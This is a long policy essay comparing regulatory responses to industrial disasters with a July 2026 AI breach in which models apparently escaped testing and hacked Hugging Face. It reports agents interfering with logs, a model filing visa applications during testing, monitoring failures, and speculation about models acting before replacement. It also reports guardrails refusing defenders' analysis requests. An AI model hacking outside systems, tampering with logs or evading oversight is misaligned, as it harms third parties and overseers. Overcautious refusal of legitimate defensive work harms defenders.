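Birkland also requires the harm to fall on a definable place or community. In July it fell on Hugging Face and, potentially, on the developers who keep data there. They did not organise the way the families of the 737 MAX victims did. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, and neither it nor OpenAI called for more regulation. The larger harm that safety researchers fear would fall on almost everyone, so no particular group has a strong reason to lobby.

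Finally, officials and the public should learn of the event at virtually the same time. They seem to have done so, but in stages. On 16 July the news was that an unidentified attacker had used AI, which sounds like a crime. Five days later the news was that a developer had lost control of its own models, and many people first heard about the 10,000 agents at the end of September.

The breach resembles the stuck valve at the Davis-Besse reactor in 1977, a technical warning that did little damage. Unlike the valve failure, the breach became public knowledge, and it was enough to get the attention of Congress.

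### Four readings of the same event

Many safety researchers read the breach as a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told the senators, "Next time, we may not be so lucky." He wants stronger monitoring and independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Casar called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of incidents. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing regulation does not cover companies' internal use of models, where this incident began.

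On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report strengthened the case for binding rules. If it is accurate, the company had the information it needed but not enough reason to act on it, and a legal duty could have provided that reason.

The breach may simply show that OpenAI ran a badly secured laboratory. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, strongly suspected a control failure and dismissed Altman's claim that the system had been "highly isolated" as "either a cop out or a marketing strategy". If so, ordinary security practice and existing law might be enough. The California lawsuit is a partial test of whether existing law is adequate. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that negligence, product liability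 and consumer protection laws may already apply, but he favours new legislation. Criminal statutes usually depend on a person's intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent did the hacking.

Hawley wants developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Liability is a sensible principle, but it would have been a weak incentive here because cleaning up a few servers costs very little for a company that was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Liability also applies only after the damage is done, when payment may be too late to matter.

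Other senators worried about China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said the Republican Joni Ernst, who also wanted stronger safeguards. The Democrat Gary Peters said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The worry about China counts somewhat against a pause like the one Sanders proposed, but much less against an audit of test environments, which would take a frontier developer little time.

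The fourth reading is that safety measures hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' guardrails blocked its requests because the material it had to submit looked like an attack. It instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and completed in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models that work "without asking anyone's permission".

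This is good evidence that refusing such requests can hinder defenders, and regulators who require models to refuse them should make exceptions for verified defenders. It is not an argument against containing models during tests, and Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expects governments to restrict powerful open models anyway. He argues that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them", so governments would then owe companies some protection.

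### Cause or accelerant

The breach almost certainly caused the lawsuit, Hawley's investigation and most of the hearing, but none of these is a new rule. Judging by their dates, most of the measures that are or could become rules had earlier causes.

Many bills to regulate AI predated the breach. One in the previous U.S. Congress would have set up an AI Safety Review Office, and a 2025 U.S. Senate bill was meant to base regulation on empirical testing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) dates from 25 June, and the Kill Switch Act was in draft by 13 July. The breach gave these proposals publicity and probably some supporters.

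The White House was already reviewing a precursor to the accord in mid-July, a proposal for a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Basu presents the accord as a response to a series of failures that included the breach. In the same week that the senators wrote to OpenAI, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over safety. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the task force's October instruction on rogue behaviour followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had predicted something like this in July, saying that the breach might not prompt regulation on its own but came on top of other "wake-up moments", including Mythos.

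Washington was therefore already moving towards more control before the breach, although this trend covered only three months. Without the breach, some kind of voluntary pact by the end of the year still seems likely, but the specific promise to keep models out of systems they should not enter seems less likely.

Further political action may follow. In October the task force adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risks in three areas, including the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. On 18 November Lieu won the Democrats' fourth-ranking leadership post in the next House, which they will control.

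Comparing versions of the FRONTIER Act from before and after the breach gives a rough check on whether the breach made the proposal stricter. The June draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden state AI rules for three years. The bill they introduced in the summer would still have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Her outline is stricter, but it came four months after the breach and about two weeks after the Democrats won the House.

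## Why some disasters tighten rules more, and for longer, than others

The table below compares the AI breach with the four accidents that led to tighter rules. Times run from the event, or from the first of the two crashes for the 737 MAX.

| Event | Deaths | First binding measure | New safety statute | Who acted | Solution ready? | Later relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 0 | Within 2 months (orders to similar plants) | No major one | NRC; utilities through INPO | Partly: a ten-mile planning zone, but little on operators | Coolant sampling, from 2000; cuts to emergency planning proposed in 2026 |
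| Piper Alpha, 1988 | 167 | About 1 year (pipeline valves) | 3 years 8 months | Ministers, a judge's inquiry, HSE | Yes: onshore safety reports and Norwegian practice | Three-yearly resubmission of safety cases, in 2005 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | Within 6 weeks (moratorium); 6 months (drilling rule) | None on drilling | Interior Department | Partly: a draft approach to safety management, but no bill | Parts of the well control rule, in 2019; the split of the regulator, in 2026 |
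| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | 9 days (directive on pilots); 4½ months (grounding) | 26 months | FAA, then Congress | No finished bill | Alerting standard for two models, in 2022; limits on Boeing's factory checks, by 2026 |
| AI breach, July 2026 | 0 | None by early December 2026 | None | White House and companies, voluntarily | Several bills, with doubtful fit | Nothing to relax |

The number of deaths does not explain how fast governments acted. Agencies that already had power over an industry could act within days or weeks, even when nobody had died, while statutes took two to four years or were never passed. Of the five cases, the AI breach is the only one in an industry without its own regulator, and the only one that has not led to a binding measure. But how quickly a measure arrived is a poor guide to its importance. The FAA's directive took nine days and amounted to a reminder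 to pilots, and a second aircraft crashed anyway. Britain's safety case requirement took almost five years to come into force and arguably changed more than anything else in the table.

The differences between these five events have at least seven plausible explanations. With more explanations than events, a determined reader can make almost any of them fit, so we cannot conclude much from comparing the events.

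### Why Congress acted on tankers and not on reactors

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that different types of disaster lead to different kinds of politics. According to Birkland's 1998 article, most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, but what happens next depends a lot on who works in the field and how they are organised. American earthquake specialists, for example, have had a federal research programme since 1977, so they have proposals to offer after an earthquake. Hurricane specialists got a comparable programme only in 2004, and the politics after a hurricane has tended to be about relief money.

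By 1989, environmental groups were organised around oil spills, and much legislation had already been drafted. The House and Senate had disagreed since 1975, largely over whether a federal liability law should override stricter state laws. In 1986 Congress created a fund to pay for spills but did not pass the law needed to collect and spend the money. Some frustrated supporters of a bill had predicted that only a catastrophic spill would end the stalemate.

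The Exxon Valdez then spilled more than ten million gallons of oil, and Birkland credits public outrage at the highly visible damage with ending the deadlock. The House passed its bill by 375 votes to 5. The Oil Pollution Act, which became law 17 months after the spill, made shipowners liable for clean-up and damages, put the fund into operation and began phasing out single-hulled tankers, a process that lasted until 2015. It also let states keep stricter liability laws. Whether federal law should leave stricter state laws in place is now in dispute over the FRONTIER Act on AI.

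Three Mile Island had few visible effects, and Birkland describes nuclear politics as already highly polarised. Opponents of nuclear power could point to the melted core, and supporters to the absence of casualties. Congress soon lost interest. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, counted 52 mentions of the accident in congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980, but only three in 1987 and 1988.

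Members also did not become noticeably stricter. In 1975 the House voted against removing a limit on the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, and in 1987, after both Three Mile Island and the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, it voted on raising the limit. Kahn found 129 members who voted both times, though the two proposals were not identical. Twenty-five switched from supporting more liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way.

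Meanwhile the NRC was working through its 176-item Action Plan and imposing requirements on every plant. It could order a new valve indicator under its existing powers, whereas only Congress could change the liability limit or settle the argument over tankers. Counting statutes therefore leaves out most of what the accident changed.

### What comparisons of many events have found

*Policy Shock* (2017), a book of conceptual essays and ten case studies, examines how industrialised democracies responded to crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Its editors chose to ask how rules change after a crisis, not whether they do. They picked cases in which some change had usually followed, so the book cannot be used to estimate how often that happens. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), lists Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy among crises that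 may have led to little change, and an American programme against acid rain, adopted in 1990, as a major reform without a crisis.

After disasters, some governments tightened standards, while others reorganised an agency, required more disclosure or gave companies stronger incentives. Some reforms were cosmetic and hid a lack of action. Asking which disaster led to the most regulation can therefore be misleading, because a new disclosure law and a new drilling standard can't be measured on the same scale.

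Kahn tested whether disasters make legislators stricter, using House votes on 380 environmental measures from 1973 to 2002. Fifteen of these measures followed one of five events: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez spill, the discovery of buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, and a gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Kahn compared each member's votes on these fifteen with their votes on other environmental measures that year. On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalists' side after a disaster.

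Kahn attributes this odd result to the bills being more ambitious. The sponsors of post-disaster bills voted with environmentalists 73% of the time, compared with 57% for other sponsors, and once Kahn allowed for the sponsor's record, the difference in support for the bills almost disappeared. Fifteen measures are a small sample, and the environmental group that selected the votes generally left out uncontested ones, presumably including the 375-to-5 vote on oil spills. The study therefore cannot show that disasters fail to move legislators, though it suggests that some of the pressure goes into bolder proposals, which then get fewer votes.

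Gun laws provide a larger sample. They suggest that an event can create pressure to act, while the party in power decides how. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found that a mass shooting leads to a 15% increase in the number of firearm bills introduced in that state over the following year. It found no significant effect on the number of laws that tighten restrictions, but where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened restrictions doubled.

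A worse disaster does not reliably lead to more reform either. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) studied 85 countries whose governments had graded their own progress in reducing disaster risk between 2007 and 2015. Sixty-three reported improvement. But countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe floods, storms and other natural hazards reported no more improvement than the rest, and if anything slightly less. These grades are weak data, since a government whose flood defences have just failed may mark itself more harshly. Storms also differ from industrial accidents because there is no operator to blame.

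Disasters can also make companies safer without any new rule. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) studied other American mines in the same state after an accident that killed at least five miners. In the second year after the accident, the death rate at those mines fell by 83% and the rate of less severe accidents by 17%. The researchers found no increase in federal inspections there, but the number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41%.

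The 83% figure is based on disasters at only five mines, so the true effect could be much smaller. But the study has a comparison group of similar workplaces that the disasters did not affect in the same way, which research on reactors and North Sea platforms lacked. It also raises the possibility that some of the improvement credited to regulators after Three Mile Island and Piper Alpha came from frightened managers who would have acted under the old rules too.

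### Testing seven explanations

**Death tolls** do not explain the differences well. Three Mile Island is the worst fit, because nobody died and the regulator still rewrote much of its rulebook. Kahn's other cases do not support the explanation either. Bhopal led in the United States to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factories' emissions, which in 2004 received $6.6 million of the Environmental Protection Agency's $8.37 billion budget. Love Canal had no comparable death toll but led to Superfund, a programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites that had spent about $30 billion by 2000. Bhopal's distance from the United States must be part of the reason for the smaller response. Kahn also points out that many waste sites had no active owner whom the government could regulate, so it had to clean them up itself.

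**Visibility.** Pictures help get a problem onto the agenda, and Luca and colleagues found that a shooting has a larger effect on the number of bills when it gets more media coverage. But Congress passed no drilling-safety law after the BP spill, even though millions of people watched oil pour from the well on live underwater video.

**A clear cause** should make reform easier because it points to a remedy. After the Lion Air crash, though, it probably made delay easier, because a quick software fix seemed to be on the way. The cause of an AI accident could be harder to establish if the system alters the record of its own actions. According to Liu, Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR told senators that the agents behind the July breach had tried to interfere with logs.

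Piper Alpha, the Exxon Valdez and thalidomide all support Kingdon's view that a solution must exist before a disaster creates the chance to pass it. The aircraft-safety act of 2020, passed after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, fits less well. Congress had just voted to let manufacturers do more of their own safety certification, and had no bill ready to restrict the practice. House investigators worked for 18 months while the victims' families kept up the pressure. Legislators can evidently write a solution after a disaster if someone holds their attention for long enough.

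For AI, a prepared bill may not be enough, because Congress could require monitoring that nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the same hearing that researchers had already seen a model reason in a form that people could not fully understand, and that they had no reliable way to monitor such systems. By contrast, engineers already knew how to build double hulls when Congress required them.

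Whether **a regulator had the power to act** explains the speed of the first measures better than anything else in the table. The exception is the explosion in West, Texas, after which an agency with the necessary powers took almost four years to issue the main rule. An agency also needs a workable plan and enough time before the next election.

**Organised opposition.** Opponents had helped to keep oil-spill legislation stuck for fourteen years, and then only five members of the House voted against it. The companies still had their lobbyists, but siding with them had probably become politically riskier. Kahn found that members were 2.1 percentage points more likely to miss a vote on a post-disaster measure, compared with an average absence rate of 9.8%, and suggested that some opponents wanted to avoid going on record.

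Opposition still makes some difference. In Kahn's data, members who took no campaign money from corporations became more likely to support environmental measures after a disaster, and support fell as the corporate share of a member's funds rose. Resistance can also come from within government. When the White House announced its AI accord, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

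An industry that wants fewer accidents may accept stricter oversight, but it may also oppose letting a regulator decide how to prevent them. Nuclear utilities accepted intrusive inspections because one company's accident could close everyone's plants. American railways also had good reason to prevent another derailment like the one in East Palestine, but they offered to install detectors voluntarily and opposed much of the rail-safety bill.

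None of these factors is a sufficient explanation by itself. Existing legal power seems to matter most for how soon the first rules come, while whether a statute passes seems to depend most on the number of votes available. A solution prepared in advance makes it easier both to issue the first rules quickly and to pass a statute. Once an event has everyone's attention, the death toll makes surprisingly little difference.

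### What makes a tightening last

Public attention cannot protect a rule for long. Kahn tracked New York Times coverage of four of the disasters, and the monthly count of articles fell to zero within three years. Many important safety rules take longer than that to write and put into practice.

The different fates of the well control rule and the chemical-safety rule suggest that a rule is more likely to last once companies have spent money complying with it. A driller that has bought a stronger blowout preventer may even want to keep the requirement, so that its competitors bear the same cost.

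This protection works for equipment but much less well for maintenance and inspection, which need funding every year. Maintenance on British platforms and inspection time at American reactors both declined while the rules stayed in force.

The legal form of a rule also affects how long it lasts, though less than one might expect. Interior Secretaries could split and reunite the offshore regulator by order. The drilling rules were harder to change, and a statute should be harder still. But Congress exempted two 737 MAX models from its own alerting standard, so even a statute can be weakened when complying with it is about to become expensive.

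### Policy regret and rules written in alarm

Rules that follow an accident often fit that accident too closely. Britain's requirement for a temporary refuge suited large fixed platforms better than mobile rigs, and the 2020 aircraft act concentrated on design, but a manufacturing failure later blew a panel off a MAX. When ministers reorganise an agency instead, they can announce the change quickly and cite it as proof of action while inspectors go on doing much the same work. Splitting the American offshore regulator was partly like this, although it came with more money for inspections.

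Governments, and companies under pressure, can also demand more safety than is worth the cost. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that the second-year improvement in mine safety came with an 11% fall in productivity. Valuing each life saved at $6.5 million, they calculated that the lost output was worth 2.7 times as much as the reduction in deaths and injuries. At $9 million a life, the top of the range they cite, it would still be worth about twice as much. Inspections of these mines had not increased, so the finding shows that people can overreact even without a bad rule, not that regulators wrote one.

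Lori Bennear, an environmental economist and co-editor of *Policy Shock*, uses "policy regret" to mean the feeling after a crisis that decision-makers had underestimated a risk and done too little about it. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, adds that people also believe the problem should have been known and corrected beforehand. After Hurricane Katrina, investigators found that engineers had designed New Orleans's levees for "standard" hurricanes, not the most severe ones. Such regret tends to come with a strong impulse to reform.

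Part of the fault may lie in how governments analyse risk before a disaster. American agencies have had to do some form of economic analysis of risk regulations since the Nixon administration. Bennear (2014), in *Economic Analysis and Policy Regret*, warns that such analysis goes wrong when extreme events are more common than a normal distribution implies, or when they occur together. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance that a flood disables both, the plant loses its backup about 100 times as often as the first calculation suggests.

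After a disaster, officials have to decide whether they had bad luck with a risk they understood (a "bad draw", in Bennear's terms) or whether the risk was greater than they thought (a "new world"). For example, a regulator might think there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk of a disaster is one in 1,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 50. If a disaster happens within a year, the probability of the higher figure rises to about 69%. The regulator should now take the danger far more seriously, but there is still about a 31% chance that the original estimate was right.

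In such cases, Bennear advises officials to "deflect and reflect". They can relieve the pressure with purely political gestures, or with measures they would have taken anyway, while they collect data and prepare for the next event. This avoids locking in a rule that may prove inappropriate. The approach is sensible for a hazard that returns every few years, such as a severe storm, but riskier for a rare industrial disaster, because the votes and the money may be gone by the time officials understand the problem. A gesture can also persuade the public that the problem is fixed.

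Lord Cullen's inquiry after Piper Alpha avoided much of this dilemma. Ministers ordered emergency valves in 1989, while the inquiry was still under way, and committed in advance to its safety recommendations, so it could take its time without losing influence. *Policy Shock* proposes permanent investigative agencies with the expertise to find the causes of a crisis and recommend reforms. Such an agency would not have to recruit experts or negotiate its powers while attention was fading. But it would still depend on others to act, as the Chemical Safety Board did after the explosion in West.

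### When a crisis corrects old neglect

The rules in place before a disaster are often too weak, so a sudden tightening afterwards may not be an overreaction. Before the Macondo blowout, companies drilled in water a mile deep without equipment ready to cap a runaway well, and Congress had barely discussed offshore safety for fourteen years. A rule that looks extreme by comparison may only bring protection up to where it should have been. Bennear's concept allows for this, since regret can be justified when it concerns measures that governments failed to adopt before a crisis, some of which would have done more good than harm.

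In ordinary times, a company has a strong reason to track the details of a rule that affects its profits, while a voter has almost no reason to study valve maintenance. Kahn notes that a highly publicised disaster can change this balance by making people aware of a risk they had never considered. Roush (1994) goes further in the doctoral thesis *Catastrophe and Control*, arguing that technological disasters enhance democracy. The thesis covers accidents including Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl. When a large system goes out of control, its politics also becomes unstable, and outsiders can question arrangements that experts had treated as settled.

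The argument is strongest where evidence of the problem had already been recorded, as it had before Three Mile Island, because the accident then draws attention to neglected warnings. It is weaker where frightened legislators must guess at the cause. Even a well-judged response corrects only the weakness that the accident exposed, which may not be the most dangerous one.

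## If the first serious AI accident cannot be undone

After every accident described so far, there were people left to investigate it. Lord Cullen could take his time over Piper Alpha, and Congress over its aircraft-safety law, because the rest of society was intact. Some AI researchers fear an accident after which nobody could do this. Their argument against waiting for a disaster has three premises:

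1. Governments usually adopt strict safety rules only after a visible catastrophe.
2. Some AI catastrophes would be irreversible, meaning that society could not recover and apply what it had learned.
3. Smaller accidents that are serious enough to change the rules may not come first.

If all three are true, a government that waits for a disaster may get one to which it cannot respond.

### Why trial and error might fail

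The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. An existential risk could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Chernobyl, Bhopal and both world wars do not qualify, because humanity as a whole recovered. People learned to manage such hazards by trial and error, seeing what happened, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom calls this approach "unworkable" for existential risks, because an existential disaster would leave no chance to learn. Governments would have to act on foresight and accept the sacrifices that prevention requires.

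An irreversible AI catastrophe would come too late to learn from, but people can still learn from laboratory tests, near misses and accidents with weaker systems, which is how engineers learn much of what they know.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes the danger seriously but sets a high standard of proof. It distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and some would adapt. Anyone who predicts a permanent outcome therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. By this standard, evidence that AI models hack or deceive is much stronger support for the early steps of a catastrophe than for the last ones. The standard is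 fair, but it would be bad policy for governments to wait to act even if an irreversible catastrophe is only moderately likely.

A different objection is that AI will do its harm gradually, leaving time to correct mistakes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the public debate into chains of argument, describes the view that people will build advanced AI step by step, that physical and infrastructural limits will slow any takeover, and that society will have time to observe, debate and respond. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares this path to electricity and computing, to which institutions adapted slowly. It suggests checking whether simple trends still predict what AI can do, and whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years.

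*AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos could find thousands of vulnerabilities in the systems that support the internet. This undercuts the claim, made by some gradualists, that AI progress is narrow. The gradualist points about step-by-step development and physical limits are harder to dismiss.

But gradual harm can also be irreversible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that AI could slowly weaken economic and political structures until some event makes them collapse permanently. Institutions might also hand decisions to AI one at a time until people had no practical way to take them back. Slow harm gives governments more time to act, but it rarely produces a focusing event.

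### Whether strict rules need a catastrophe

Governments have already tightened some AI rules without a disaster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. In early 2026, Chinese regulators restricted the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, while officials warned that it might misread an instruction and delete important data.

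These measures are fairly mild. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the British institute Chatham House, that most AI governance stops at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few efforts would constrain frontier AI development. They think rapid international progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. Governments can evidently impose a reporting duty without a disaster, but it may still take one to produce a rule that stops a company from training a model.

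Some safety advocates replied in 2026 that industrial accidents are the wrong comparison. The ministers who regulated the Piper Alpha oil platform were not personally at risk from an accident there, they argued, but a single AI accident could kill everyone, including the people in power. If leaders understood this, they would treat AI like the threat of war and act without waiting for a disaster. Their main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

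In the nuclear precedent, governments that grasped the danger raced to build the bomb. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but never agreed on the terms. Leaders who believe that AI could kill them may also believe that a rival's AI is the greater threat. Fear of a disaster can move governments to act, though perhaps towards an arms race.

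### Whether a warning would come first

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the pessimistic view that "superintelligences don't give warning shots." On this view, an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any warning would come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they needed to hurry and build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

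A recoverable AI failure seems likely to come before an irreversible one, though this is far from certain. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expects its successor to have different goals might act before it is ready. A model might also overestimate its chances of success, because models are very good at some tasks and poor at others. The July 2026 breach was arguably an early warning of this kind.

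An early warning can also achieve little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the computer worm that graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988. Morris wanted to count the machines on the internet, but the program spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Experts had already described the weaknesses it exploited. The government prosecuted Morris, and the Pentagon's research agency funded a team to respond to such emergencies, but the internet's insecure design remained and became much harder to change once the internet was commercial.

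### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how these uncertainties combine. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of the real risk.

Suppose recoverable warnings occur on average once every five years (0.2 a year) and irreversible catastrophes once every twenty (0.05 a year). The chance that a warning comes first is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. Suppose also that half of all warnings lead to effective rules, which take four years to arrive. The chance that no catastrophe occurs in those four years is e^(−0.05 × 4), or about 0.82. The chance that waiting for a warning succeeds is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.82, or about 0.33.

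The next table changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Chance of success if halved | Chance of success if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings per year | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Irreversible catastrophes per year | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Share of warnings that lead to effective rules | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Years from warning to rules | 4 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Doubling the number of warnings helps little, because a warning already comes before the catastrophe four times out of five. The share of warnings that lead to effective rules matters most. But even if every warning produced perfect rules the same day, waiting for one would still fail one time in five, because the catastrophe would come first.

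Several assumptions make the result too pessimistic. The model counts only the first warning. If each later warning had the same chance of producing rules, the chance of success would rise to about 0.55. The model also assumes that today's AI is as dangerous as the AI of 2035. If no irreversible catastrophe were possible for the first five years, the chance of success would be about 0.42, even with only the first warning counted.

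Other assumptions in the model are too generous. It assumes that effective rules remove the danger completely, but no safety rule in the earlier cases did. It also assumes that warnings and catastrophes arrive independently and at constant rates, whereas faster AI progress could bring more of both.

### What makes a warning work

In 2026, advocates of halting frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for judging a possible warning shot. The event must be likely, and it must come early enough for a response to matter. It must be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, and it must turn them against further AI development. A suitable policy must also be available. The framework's case assessments omit this last criterion because it depends more on preparation than on the event.

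| Possible warning | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that AI helped to cause | Shocking, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI; likely to increase demand for AI in medicine; could overwhelm governments while AI development continued |
| AI in military command systems | Already in use | Largely secret and gradual; armed forces see its benefits |
| Armed robots used against people | Footage would be shocking | People get used to each step; blame may fall on police or manufacturers; robots can spare soldiers' lives |
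| AI-written software that transforms drones | Could alarm security officials | Likely to prompt more military investment in AI |
| AI-driven cyberattack on infrastructure | Likely, and people would notice at once; AI's role may be fairly easy to detect | Few would be surprised; companies would sell AI as the defence; a foreign attacker could draw the blame |

Under this framework, there may well be no warning that leads to an adequate response. These judgments are informed guesses about hypothetical events, and they depend on what one wants a warning to achieve. A pandemic that led governments to screen all orders for synthetic DNA would fail as a warning if the goal were to turn people against AI development, but the screening might still prevent the next pandemic.

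Attribution is a more general problem. Other safety advocates call it callous and mistaken to hope for a warning shot, and offer a scenario in which an AI system running intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on or settled on another explanation. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now see such different versions of the news that they may not take the same warning from an event. On this view, people learn from a disaster only what they are already prepared to understand, so advocates must explain the danger beforehand, as they would if no disaster were coming.

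That is a good reason not to rely on a warning, but it is also a reason to plan for one. Someone who expects a policy window can draft a law in advance and get to know the officials who would need it.

The event that changes the law may also have little to do with catastrophe. Bracy reports that at a conference in Dublin in June 2026, the data-protection specialist Simon MacDougall said the biggest event does not always drive new regulation. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University pointed to society's "very low tolerance for harm to children". A scandal involving chatbots and teenagers could produce a strict AI law that does not address loss of control.

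### Lessons from three earlier crises

Chatham House examined three crises to find out when a shock leads to lasting rules. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time. Experts understood how the crisis spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. New capital requirements and an international Financial Stability Board followed.

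In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. A lone researcher stopped it by registering a web address, but it still cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but international rules changed very little because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

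COVID-19 did far more damage than either, but governments disputed its origin, competed for vaccines and worked through a World Health Organization that could not enforce anything.

The study concludes from these cases that durable rules are more likely under four conditions: the problem is clear and undeniable, the harm falls about equally on all the major powers, people accept technical expertise in the field, and governments already have ways to coordinate in it. Because the study compares three crises chosen for their differences, it cannot show how much each condition matters. COVID-19 hit every major power and still produced weak rules, so shared harm is not enough on its own.

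The conditions are discouraging for AI. The July breach hit one company directly, and AI has no equivalent of a central bank. An AI failure that froze financial markets worldwide might be the accident most likely to produce international rules, since finance ministries would know what to do. But those rules would probably concern financial markets and might not cover the training of dangerous models.

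### Tightening rules before a disaster

Near-miss reporting is the most modest alternative to waiting for an accident. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on aviation, where companies fly the aircraft, one agency regulates them and a separate body investigates accidents. Without that separation, companies tend to hide incidents or regulators politicise them. The paper also supports a proposal to separate AI incident reporting from legal liability, so that reporting a mistake does not expose a company to a lawsuit. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers partly does this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code sets a reporting deadline of two days for the most serious infrastructure disruptions and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

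A duty to report harm can still leave out near misses, the events that matter most here. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses national AI policies and checks separately whether a country requires incident reports and whether those reports explicitly cover near misses. The July breach showed that California's law can fail to cover a loss of control that hurts nobody.

Reporting alone would not have prevented Three Mile Island either, because the warning from Davis-Besse was already in writing. In the illustrative model, more warnings barely improve the odds. A reporting system would do more good if an agency had to answer each serious report by a fixed date, either by imposing a new requirement or by publishing its reason for not doing so.

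Laws drafted in advance address the weakest point in the model, the share of warnings that lead to action. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to it. For AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability while keeping current, safe applications available. No major power seems close to signing such a treaty, but in 1985 few people expected the nuclear safety conventions that governments adopted within months of Chernobyl. A draft can be a poor fit for the accident that eventually happens, as the AI Kill Switch Act may have been. Chatham House therefore recommends drafting separate modules that governments can combine once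 they know what has happened.

Emergency plans would shorten the delay. Chatham House suggests temporary powers, such as demanding data from a company or restricting a system, that would take effect under conditions set in advance. Courts could review their use. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese AI rules still mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

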